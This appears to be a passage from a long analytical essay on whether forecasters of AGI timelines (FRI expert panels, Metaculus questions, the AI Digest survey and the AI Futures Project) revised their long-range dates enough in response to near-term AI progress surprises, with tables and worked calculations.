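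Panelists forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale devised by statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panelists spread their probability over the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculates each person's expected level. The institute could match the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times.

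| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

About 74% of the panelists stayed within one point of their first answer, but that range allows for large changes. One point is a full level on the scale, the difference between credit cards and electricity, so a panelist could move most of that distance and still be counted in the 74%. To raise an expected level by 0.20, a panelist has to shift 20 percentage points of probability up by one level, for example from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The superforecasters' rise over nine months is equivalent to shifting 39 points in this way, which few people would call trivial.

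The large individual moves are less impressive. Of the 264 panelists, about 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by as much, or roughly 40 people against 29. Chance could easily produce that difference. Much of the movement probably comes from people answering a vague question differently on a different day.

The pass-through rule gives some idea of whether the average moved far enough. Under this rule, a justified revision equals the surprise multiplied by the correlation between the near-term result and the distant outcome, with the revision and the surprise both measured in standard deviations. In 2026 the experts gave on average 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 and the rest to lower levels, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.15 levels. Across the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variance to disagreement between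 experts and half to each person's own uncertainty, so a typical expert's own standard deviation is nearer 0.8. The experts therefore revised by a quarter of a standard deviation, and the superforecasters, by the same calculation, by a little under half.

If nine months of AI news was a one-standard-deviation surprise, the experts revised their forecasts as though the correlation were 0.25, and the superforecasters as though it were about 0.45. Three plausible ways of linking a test score to a distant milestone gave correlations of 0.15 to 0.21. Even if the surprise was twice as large, the experts' revision implies a correlation of about 0.12, which is defensible. The revisions on this question show no clear sign of underreaction.

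The panelists mostly revised their forecasts in the middle of the scale. Among the matched experts, the share who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice rose from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century." But the experts' average probability for level 9 or above, which would mean something like AGI transforming society, was 32% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. Many panelists seem to have become more confident that AI will matter as much as electricity without becoming much more confident that it will matter more. That would be sensible if the year's evidence was mainly about how useful today's kind of AI can be, since better coding agents make it less likely that AI will disappoint but don't show that anything on the scale of the agricultural revolution is near.

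The superforecasters, who had expected less progress, moved about twice as far as the experts, as they should have. This cut the gap between the two groups by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The panelists had nine months of news to respond to, whereas four months of argument in 2022 had produced very little convergence.

### The AGI date has no second reading

In the same survey, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The update that the institute measured was in answers to the impact question, although its article on the survey is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's accounts of the next two surveys, which ran until 7 July 2026, give no new AGI date.

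The panel offers no direct evidence on whether AGI dates are sticky. Its superforecasters now expect AGI sooner than its experts do, whereas in the tournament the superforecasters thought AGI by 2030 much less likely than the experts did. This reversal may reflect changed minds, but it may also reflect different participants, a different definition of AGI, and the switch from asking for the chance by a fixed year to asking for a median date.

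AI progress, however, has overtaken the panel's short-range forecasts several times. In the last weeks of 2025, the panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the forecasts, soon after the survey closed.

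This is much weaker evidence than it looks. A reader's comment under the article points out that the test then had 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the problems that some AI could solve. With 15 problems, a score of 33% is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, and lucky runs can raise the result because the question counts the best score by any model. The experts do seem to have expected too little, but two more solved problems don't justify moving an AGI forecast by years.

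The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon were also low, and a single new model almost reached them before the spring survey had closed. GPT-5.2's result was about four months old by then. Either the panelists hadn't drawn a general lesson from it, or they had but didn't raise their forecasts enough.

### When a forecaster discounts a result in advance

Another benchmark, ForecastBench, tests AI systems on forecasting, the panelists' own skill, by comparing the systems' predictions with those that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel estimated when an AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

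Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's description of the superforecasters as "bullish". Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the reasons it quotes from the panelists are good. The human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, where quick access to numbers matters more than judgment. Organizers also test many systems every two weeks, and as one panelist put it, "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

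These superforecasters had expected an early AI win and said beforehand that it wouldn't mean much, in effect predicting a low correlation. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. A few months earlier, Good Judgment's article had put the superforecasters almost 50% ahead of the nearest AI on those questions.

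How far AI has overtaken people at forecasting is still a little unclear. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found ten professional forecasters ahead of a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. A superforecaster who gave a date of 2028 was too late, though not by much. If that person had also said that beating the benchmark would prove little, it was consistent to leave an AGI date of 2047 unchanged in July, but that justification doesn't hold for anyone who thought of it only after the result.

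### A famous problem falls early

In the late summer of 2025, the panel estimated when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert probabilities of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving 30% or less and another quarter 81% or more. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the best-known problem on the list.

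The panel did much better here than the AI researchers who had put such a result in about 2054. Still, the median expert gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and it happened about a year before then. Some of the forecasts were low because of the prize rules, not the difficulty of the mathematics. The rules require at least two years between a solution's publication and an award, and many panelists considered the 2027 and 2030 dates almost impossible for that reason. If the question requires an award, a proof from November 2026 can't count before late 2028, and the low 2027 forecast may still be right on a technicality.

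How much an early proof should change an AGI forecast depends on how much more likely the proof was if AGI comes soon. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter between 2039 and 2050. The odds of arrival before 2039 therefore start at one to three. If an early proof is k times as likely when AGI arrives before 2039 as when it arrives later, the proof multiplies those odds by k.

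| k | Probability of AGI before 2039 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2050 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 2047 |
| 2 | 40% | 2044 or 2045 |
| 3 | 50% | 2039 |

The calculation spreads the probability evenly between 2039 and 2050. An expert who kept the date at 2050 after the proof would have to believe that k is close to 1, meaning that AI is about as likely to help settle the Riemann hypothesis if AGI is 13 years away as if it is 40 years away.

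How far panelists should revise their AGI dates depends on the reasons they gave for their forecasts. Those with high forecasts stressed that mathematics is well structured and that a computer can verify a proof. For them, an early success in mathematics is relatively weak evidence about law or management, and k might reasonably be 1.2 or so. Many of those with low forecasts had argued that present AI can only recombine known techniques, that the remaining problems need deep new concepts, and that machines would need an entirely new architecture to supply them. The proof is strong evidence against that view. If they gave late AGI dates for the same reason, those dates should now be much earlier.

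Oddly, this means the panelists most surprised by the proof should revise their AGI dates most, even though they probably trusted mathematical benchmarks least. Panelists who gave a low probability because of the prize rules have hardly anything to revise.

Other reasons for late dates remain. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2030 about half the panel would still consider AI's limited ability to generalize a serious weakness, and that 55% would still consider metacognition one. Metacognition here includes knowing what one doesn't know and learning on the job. Proving one theorem, however hard, doesn't show that AI has overcome either weakness. The forecast for physical embodiment was also 50%, but the panel's definition of AGI doesn't require embodiment.

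### Asking what the panel will say

The panel's broadest question about the near future described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The institute first reported the average expert's answer of 23% for the rapid scenario as the chance that it would happen, which the question had not asked for.

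titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the difference. Imagine someone who thinks rapid progress 23% likely. This person also expects that the panel would pick "rapid" 90% of the time if progress were rapid, and 20% of the time if it weren't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%, well above the person's own belief. Asking for a percentage of panelists, as the institute did, takes the answer further still from a probability. A person could be almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", or only half sure, and would write 30% in both cases. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted to having answered a different question from the one on the page.

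The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It kept the question because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes, so the institute can pay for accurate forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the panel's organizers, said that an obstinate panelist's forecast of what colleagues will say can be more informative than that person's own opinion. titotal accepts that scoreable questions have value but would ask for the plain probability as well. That seems right, because the extra question takes little effort and without it nobody can tell whether an answer reflects a panelist's own view of AI or their view of the other panelists. titotal also notes that this was one of 18 questions and does not regard the rest as suspect.

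The AGI question has a milder form of the same problem. It asks for a probability and a year, which avoids the confusion over percentages, but panelists are forecasting when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2044 and thinks colleagues will take three years to agree should answer 2047.

This wording can also make a forecast change less than the forecaster's own view. Suppose the Riemann proof persuades a panelist that AGI will come ten years sooner, but the panelist thinks most colleagues will remain unimpressed for years. The panelist's honest answer to the institute's question then moves by less than ten years. If every panelist privately revised their date and assumed that nobody else had, the published date would lag behind all of their opinions. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Also asking panelists when they personally expect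 AGI would show it.

### How much the panelists think the near term matters

Two later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute show indirectly how strongly panelists connect the next few years with the distant future. Both asked for one forecast assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (June and July), forecast US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Forecast yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 were 1.65 million and 500,000, respectively.

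These answers imply how much the panelists should revise their long-range forecasts when their near-term expectations change. A panelist who moves ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one after a run of surprises should raise their catastrophe forecast by a tenth of the difference between 2% and 10%, or 0.8 points. Their forecast of life expectancy in 2100 should rise by one year, and their forecast of deaths in 2050 should fall by about 115,000. These shifts are modest but not zero, so few of these panelists can consistently say that what happens to AI by 2030 has no bearing on outcomes 25 to 75 years away.

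The choice of scenarios limits what these figures can show. A commenter on titotal's article argues that even the "slow" scenario is ambitious, since it has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecast a general household robot for 2032. If so, the gap between slow and rapid leaves out a future in which AI stalls, and surprises that make a stall less likely would move the distant forecasts by more than these figures suggest. The median for each scenario may also come from a different expert.

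The institute holds each panelist's answers, so it could check the rate directly. If it repeated the question about the three scenarios, it could identify the panelists who now expect faster progress by 2030 and see whether they had moved their forecasts for 2050 and 2100 by as much as their own conditional answers imply.

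## Forecasting platforms and open surveys

Two Metaculus questions about general AI have been open since 2020. One describes a fairly modest system and the other a much more capable one, so their histories show how the same crowd revised both a nearer and a more distant forecast date as new models came out.

### The two Metaculus questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier milestone. A single system has to do four things:

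- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in mathematics on the SAT, the US college admission exam, reading images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten past exams
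- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play

Matthew Barnett opened the harder Metaculus question in August 2020. Besides the two-hour Turing test, it requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions, an average of 90% on the MMLU exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems. One unified system must meet all four requirements, so a collection of specialist programs would not count. Language models have probably passed the exam and programming thresholds already, which leaves the Turing test and the model car.

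The rules for settling the easier question, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, allow either a demonstration of the system's abilities or a "confident credible statement by its developers". If people disagree, the question's author picks two AI experts and the three of them vote. The official date is the day the system's abilities first became public, even if the vote comes much later, so a forecast can reasonably put some probability on dates that have already passed.

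### The median date since 2020

In mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The median forecast in early 2020 had been about 25 years later. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were also released between the two forecasts, so GPT-4 can account for only part of the change.

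The table gives later readings, some of them from the Longterm Wiki, a website that stores copies of the pages it cites. Judging by the number of participants, the late 2024 reading dates from shortly before OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | Years left | General AI | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | 31 | – | – |
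| Mid-2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Late 2024, before o3 | October 2027 | about 3 | July 2032 | about 8 |
| Early 2025, after o3 | February 2027 | about 2 | April 2030 | 5.1 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 1.8 | – | – |
| End of August 2025, after GPT-5 | April 2027 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | 1.8 | October 2033 | 8.0 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
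| Late February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | 2.1 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 2.0 | February 2033 | 6.7 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | about 1 | November 2030 | about 4 |

The mid-2023 forecast of January 2026 was too early, as the question was still open after that month. Forecasters had already moved the date to October 2027 by late 2024, according to Metaculus.

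After o3, the Metaculus forecasts for general AI and weakly general AI both moved earlier. By February 2025, the date for general AI had moved from July 2032 to April 2030. The date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2027 to February 2027 in a reading from some time in the first half of 2025. Allowing for the months that had passed, the remaining time fell by about 31% for general AI and by 25% to 30% for weakly general AI. Forecasters would make roughly equal percentage cuts like these if they believed progress had become faster.

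OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 made little immediate difference to forecasts on Metaculus, where the median date for weakly general AI was 2 May 2027 in July and 19 April 2027 at the end of August. But by mid-October the forecast for general AI was October 2033, three and a half years later than in February, while the forecast for weakly general AI had moved only six months later.

Measured progress does not explain the delay. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was on trend, although the public saw it as a flop. Since September 2024, Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times as fast as before. But opinions had changed about how much those scores meant. In interviews with Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025, people in the industry argued that AI could not do significant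 jobs until it became far more reliable or could learn continuously. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Metaculus forecasters may have lowered their estimate of how closely benchmarks track general AI, which can justify a later date even when every score meets expectations.

Karpathy changed his mind two months later, after trying the new coding agents, and Wiblin describes tens of thousands of other programmers doing the same. The Metaculus median date moved only four months earlier between late October 2025 and June 2026, with a brief dip to September 2032 in March, according to the Longterm Wiki. In the same period the best 80% time horizon reached three hours, which Todd says most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year.

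The range of likely dates for general AI on Metaculus narrowed between late October 2025 and June 2026, which the median does not show. In October, the crowd gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving after June 2045. By the following June, it gave the same chance of arrival after June 2041. The date by which it gave a 25% chance of arrival moved later, from October 2028 to March 2029. Forecasters now thought a very long wait was less likely, but they were no more confident of an early arrival.

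In the second half of the year, the Metaculus median moved by more than two years, to 8 November 2030. That reading dates from either July or October. If it dates from October, the change could reflect the open mathematical problem that AI seems to have solved in September. In either case, forecasters who can update within hours took at least half a year to respond to agents that had changed many programmers' minds in December.

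### Near and far on three measures

The move in the second half of 2026 allows a direct comparison, because both questions have a full range of dates before and after it.

| Measure | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | June 2028 to September 2027, 0.8 years earlier | February 2033 to November 2030, 2.3 years earlier |
| Cut in remaining time, allowing for the months that passed | 41% to 48% | 34% to 36% |
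| Probability of arrival by the June median date | 50% to about 59% | 50% to about 60% |

The two forecasts shifted by practically the same amount in probability, with nine or ten points crossing the old median in each case (assuming a straight line between the published dates). This suggests that the crowd changed its mind about both questions to the same degree. In calendar years, the distant date moved almost three times as far as the near one, which on its own might make the general AI forecast look volatile. As a share of the remaining time, it moved somewhat less than the near one, which on its own might make the forecast look a little slow to change.

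The pattern was less consistent before June 2026. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the near date moved eight months later while the distant date moved four months earlier. For almost a year, forecasts kept placing the weakly general milestone about two years away.

Part of this drift is what probability theory requires when the early dates in a forecast pass without the event. In mid-October 2025, Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 12 March 2026, which implies about 30% by late June. Nobody had announced such a system by then. Removing that 30% and scaling up the rest moves the median from August 2027 to the autumn of 2029. The actual median in June was 23 June 2028, more than a year earlier. Other news had therefore probably pulled the date earlier, even though the published median moved later. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because some of the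 30% came from old forecasts that nobody had updated, and because a vote could still decide that an existing system qualified. But a later median does not by itself show that forecasters have become more pessimistic.

### Who is forecasting, and when they last looked

Metaculus' *FAQ* describes the community prediction as a median of users' forecasts weighted by recency. An old forecast stays in the pool with a smaller weight until its owner changes it. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that enters a user's old forecast again with the current date. This helps the median reflect what people think now, but a user who presses the button out of habit makes a stale forecast count as a fresh one.

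The weighting lets a small number of active users move the median. By the platform's rule of thumb, the median on a question with n participants moves substantially after about √n new forecasts, which is roughly 44 for the general AI question and its 1,900 or so participants. The median could be well informed if those 44 forecasters follow AI news closely, but it could also move for no good reason if they are newcomers sent by a popular video.

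The general AI question grew from 1,499 participants in February 2025 to about 1,800 by October. The roughly 300 newcomers had all entered forecasts recently, so they counted for more than their one-sixth share. They could explain a good part of the three-and-a-half-year delay even if no earlier participant became more sceptical. The weakly general question gives clearer evidence about the weeks around GPT-5, because only 11 people joined between the July and August readings. Its forecast barely moved, which probably means that few people changed their minds.

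Forecasters may also put little thought into each forecast. Metaculus lets users vote on "key factors" that would bring a date forward or push it back. In late October 2025, a Chinese war over Taiwan had 27 votes on Anthony's question, and a joke about an AI attending art school in Vienna had 22. A factor about whether agents could reliably complete chains of more than 50 steps, which is close to what METR measures, had one vote.

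### Criteria that miss general ability

The question's criteria are a bigger weakness in the series than the crowd is. A company could in principle train a system to pass the tests for weakly general AI without making it good at much else, but so far the problem seems to have been the opposite. No company has much reason to teach a frontier model Montezuma's Revenge or to keep past SAT exams out of its training data, so a model could be capable enough in every ordinary sense without anyone showing that it meets the criteria. This may be why the crowd's 2023 forecast failed on this question, while most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low.

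The harder question could also resolve too easily. On Manifold, a play-money site, the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* implied a 76% chance that the system that settles the question won't deserve to be called AGI. Only seven people had traded in it, so it shows little more than that some forecasters share the worry.

Metaculus forecasts suggest that the questions measure somewhat different things. A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. In the second half of 2026 the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, September 2027, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. In late October 2025 the difference was almost three years. Adding medians is only approximate, and 357 people had answered the question about the gap, compared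 with 1,900 for general AI. Still, superintelligent AI arriving before general AI makes sense only if the obstacle is the general AI question's requirement that a robot assemble a model Ferrari. A forecaster who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly has good reason to leave the Metaculus date for general AI unchanged when a model does well in mathematics.

### The survey that was open when o3 arrived

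AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran an open survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI happened to announce o3 during that period, on 20 December. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), respondents forecast where five benchmarks, OpenAI's own risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology would stand at the end of 2025. They could skip any question, and 421 people remained after filtering. The AI Futures Project counts 138 leaderboard entries from before the o3 announcement and 275 from after it.

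Forecasts from the second group were generally higher. The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score had been 2% before OpenAI reported about 24% for o3. Epoch AI puts the first group's median forecast about 30 points below the final result of 40.7% and the second group's about 10 points above it, or roughly 11% and 51%. By the end of 2024, o3's score had therefore already passed the first group's median forecast for the end of 2025. (Epoch AI writes "30%" and "10%", but these have to be percentage points, since a forecast 30% lower than 40.7% would be about 28%, which is above o3's score.)

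The jump reading from the earlier arithmetic implies how large the revision should have been. Because a score can't exceed 100%, this comparison uses odds, the number of problems solved for each one failed. o3 raised the odds about 15-fold, from 1:49 to nearly 1:3. If this was a pure jump and the rest of the year went as the first group had expected, the forecast should have risen from 11% to about 66%. The second group forecast 51%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On a logarithmic scale of odds, the second group's revision reflected about four fifths of the surprise, while the outcome justified a little over three fifths.

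So the respondents overreacted slightly, and some of that was not their fault. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, while Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, gave o3 at most 18.7%. The first group had presumably also expected a strong new model at some point in 2025, so o3 brought forward part of the progress already in their forecasts. In May 2025, an Epoch AI staff member made a larger version of the same mistake, expecting a score well above 50% by December and considering even 75% reasonable.

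The overshoot did not last. Todd reports that the best FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September 2026. In August 2025, as a member of the expert panel, Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI Digest's respondents had expected more than 32% by the end of 2025. Expectations for this benchmark therefore seem to have fallen during 2025, as the Metaculus dates moved later, just before the fastest gains.

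The survey also asked when HLMI would arrive, so it could have shown whether the same surprise changed forecasts of a distant date. But Binksmith and colleagues publish only one distribution of HLMI dates for all respondents, with a median of 2030, and neither they nor Epoch AI report it separately for people who answered before and after o3. The nearest substitute is the general AI question on Metaculus, where the median forecast moved more than two years earlier over the same winter. The survey question asked when machines would do every *cognitive* task better and more cheaply than people, so the AI Futures Project describes the milestone correctly, and Epoch AI is wrong to suggest that it included robotics.

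Even a complete comparison would have weaknesses. Different people answered in January than in early December, and those who follow AI news closely enough to respond after a big announcement may have been more optimistic to begin with. The organizers also updated the scores printed on the form after o3, several weeks into the survey, so even later respondents who had never heard of o3 would have started from a higher number.

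### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

AI Digest's respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast. If they had judged their own uncertainty well, about 80% of the ranges would have contained the result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
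| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

The respondents did well on benchmarks, except on Cybench. Part of their error there came from the form, which gave the best existing score as 35%. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, but the organizers didn't know. If respondents had expected the same growth in odds from the correct starting point, their median would have been about 71%, cutting the 20-point error by almost half. Epoch AI found other reasons in the respondents' comments. Some did not extrapolate the trend, and many thought companies would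 avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

The 40% median forecast for FrontierMath looks almost perfect only because it combines one group whose forecasts were far too low with another whose forecasts were somewhat too high. A reader who saw only the combined figure would conclude that nobody had needed to revise anything.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue, and a wrong starting value again explains only part of the error. The form gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the corrected figure. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. Respondents greatly overestimated how much public concern would rise, so they weren't too cautious about everything to do with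 AI.

The AI Futures Project notes that the year's results would "naively" put HLMI on track for 2030, since the benchmark forecasts were about right and the typical respondent expected HLMI by then. But respondents with later dates forecast the AI research benchmarks about equally well, so the results don't support one group's date over the other's. Those with later dates had an average score of +0.059, against −0.014 for the rest (higher is better, p = 0.39).

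However, the comparison covers a narrow range of opinion. Nine tenths of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the later group consisted mostly of people with dates in the 2030s. It is unknown whether forecasters who expect HLMI in the 2060s would have predicted the 2025 benchmark results as well. That question matters more here, because their timelines could shorten the most if the fast near-term results do bear on HLMI.

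AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran their survey again for 2026, with forecasts for the end of December. It closed on 25 January, after the coding agents of late 2025 had come out but before Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

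## Forecasters who publish their models and revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its published model repeatedly since April 2025, and its records show how much of each revision came from new data and how much from the forecasters changing their minds. By contrast, when the Metaculus median moved by more than two years in the second half of 2026, no outsider could tell which news had moved it.

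### From a time horizon to a date

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) sets out the version of December 2025. It starts from METR's 80% time horizon and its doubling time. The forecaster then chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, which for Kokotajlo was three years of human work. At a constant speed, these numbers would already give a date, but the model changes the speed along the way:

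- Companies probably can't keep adding computing power and researchers at today's rate, because chips, energy and investment are limited. This slows growth.
- AI does a growing share of AI research, which speeds growth up.
- Each doubling of the time horizon may come more easily than the last. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so a trend that leads there has to become steeper than exponential at some point.

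After the automated coder, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI makes all human researchers obsolete. It then estimates, much more roughly, when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls this milestone top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and treats it as AGI.

Many of the inputs are guesses, so each forecaster enters a range for each one, and the program simulates many futures with values from those ranges. The median across the simulations is the model's date. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs put the automated coder in late 2030. He then moved the date to mid-2032 by hand, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He moved the TED-AI date a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. These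 changes made the gap between the two milestones three years shorter than the model's. Kokotajlo moved the model's dates one year later, although his intuition was that the automated coder was less than five years away.

The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on the shape of the growth curve. When Kokotajlo replaced his steeper-than-exponential curve with a plain exponential and kept his other inputs the same, the date moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed a doubling time of about four months, it was 2030. Researchers cannot yet tell from measurements which curve is right. METR (2026), which supplies data for the model, pointed out in January that the result is highly sensitive to this choice and that there is little data on it. METR also doubted that a three-year time horizon has a clear meaning. Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes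 people months involves other people.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates since 2018

Both forecasters were predicting dates for AGI long before they had a model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects these predictions, mostly from public statements. The table lists Kokotajlo's, plus a later one from the April 2026 update.

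| When | Median date for AGI | Years left | Basis or recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 52 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 30 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | A 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
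| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 | No change |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3.4 | An argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | 4.4 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4.6 | Progress slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 | The new model |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3.2 | Faster progress in coding |

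Kokotajlo's forecast moved 20 years earlier between 2018 and early 2020, but he had raised the chance of AGI by 2040 only from 30% to 40%, about the same shift in probability as the Metaculus crowd made in the second half of 2026. His forecast then moved another 20 years earlier within a single year. OpenAI released GPT-3 during that year, but the milestone also changed from AGI to a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer affect the outcome. That point need not coincide with AGI.

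From December 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027, though OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced o3 in that time. A forecaster should keep the same date if progress matches expectations, and a 2027 median already assumed very fast progress.

Lifland's revisions are the clearest case of a near-term surprise moving a distant date. In 2021 his median was about 2060, with a chance of a little over 10% by 2036. In July 2022 he wrote that he "(and the crowd) badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". The tournament's participants also underestimated progress on these two benchmarks. He moved his median to about 2050 and his probability by 2036 to about 20%. Allowing for the year that had passed, this cut the remaining time by about a quarter. AI researchers surveyed that summer still forecast HLMI for 2060.

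The reasons for Lifland's later moves are harder to check. By January 2024 his median was 2038, and by mid-2024 it was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks he moved the second time partly because he had been spending time around people whose forecasts were earlier. In December 2024 he moved to 2032, after early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected and AI scored higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed.

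### Later dates in 2025

During 2025, Lifland's date for AGI moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November, and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to 2030. The Guardian and other newspapers overstated the change by comparing 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with output from the new model. In a skewed distribution the most likely year comes well before the median, so this comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

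The new model did give much later dates than the old one. With Lifland's inputs at their median values, the "superhuman coder" of the 2025 model arrived in January 2027 in the old version and December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five years:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the time horizon's growth and related inputs | about 1 year |
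| Less help from AI in research before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

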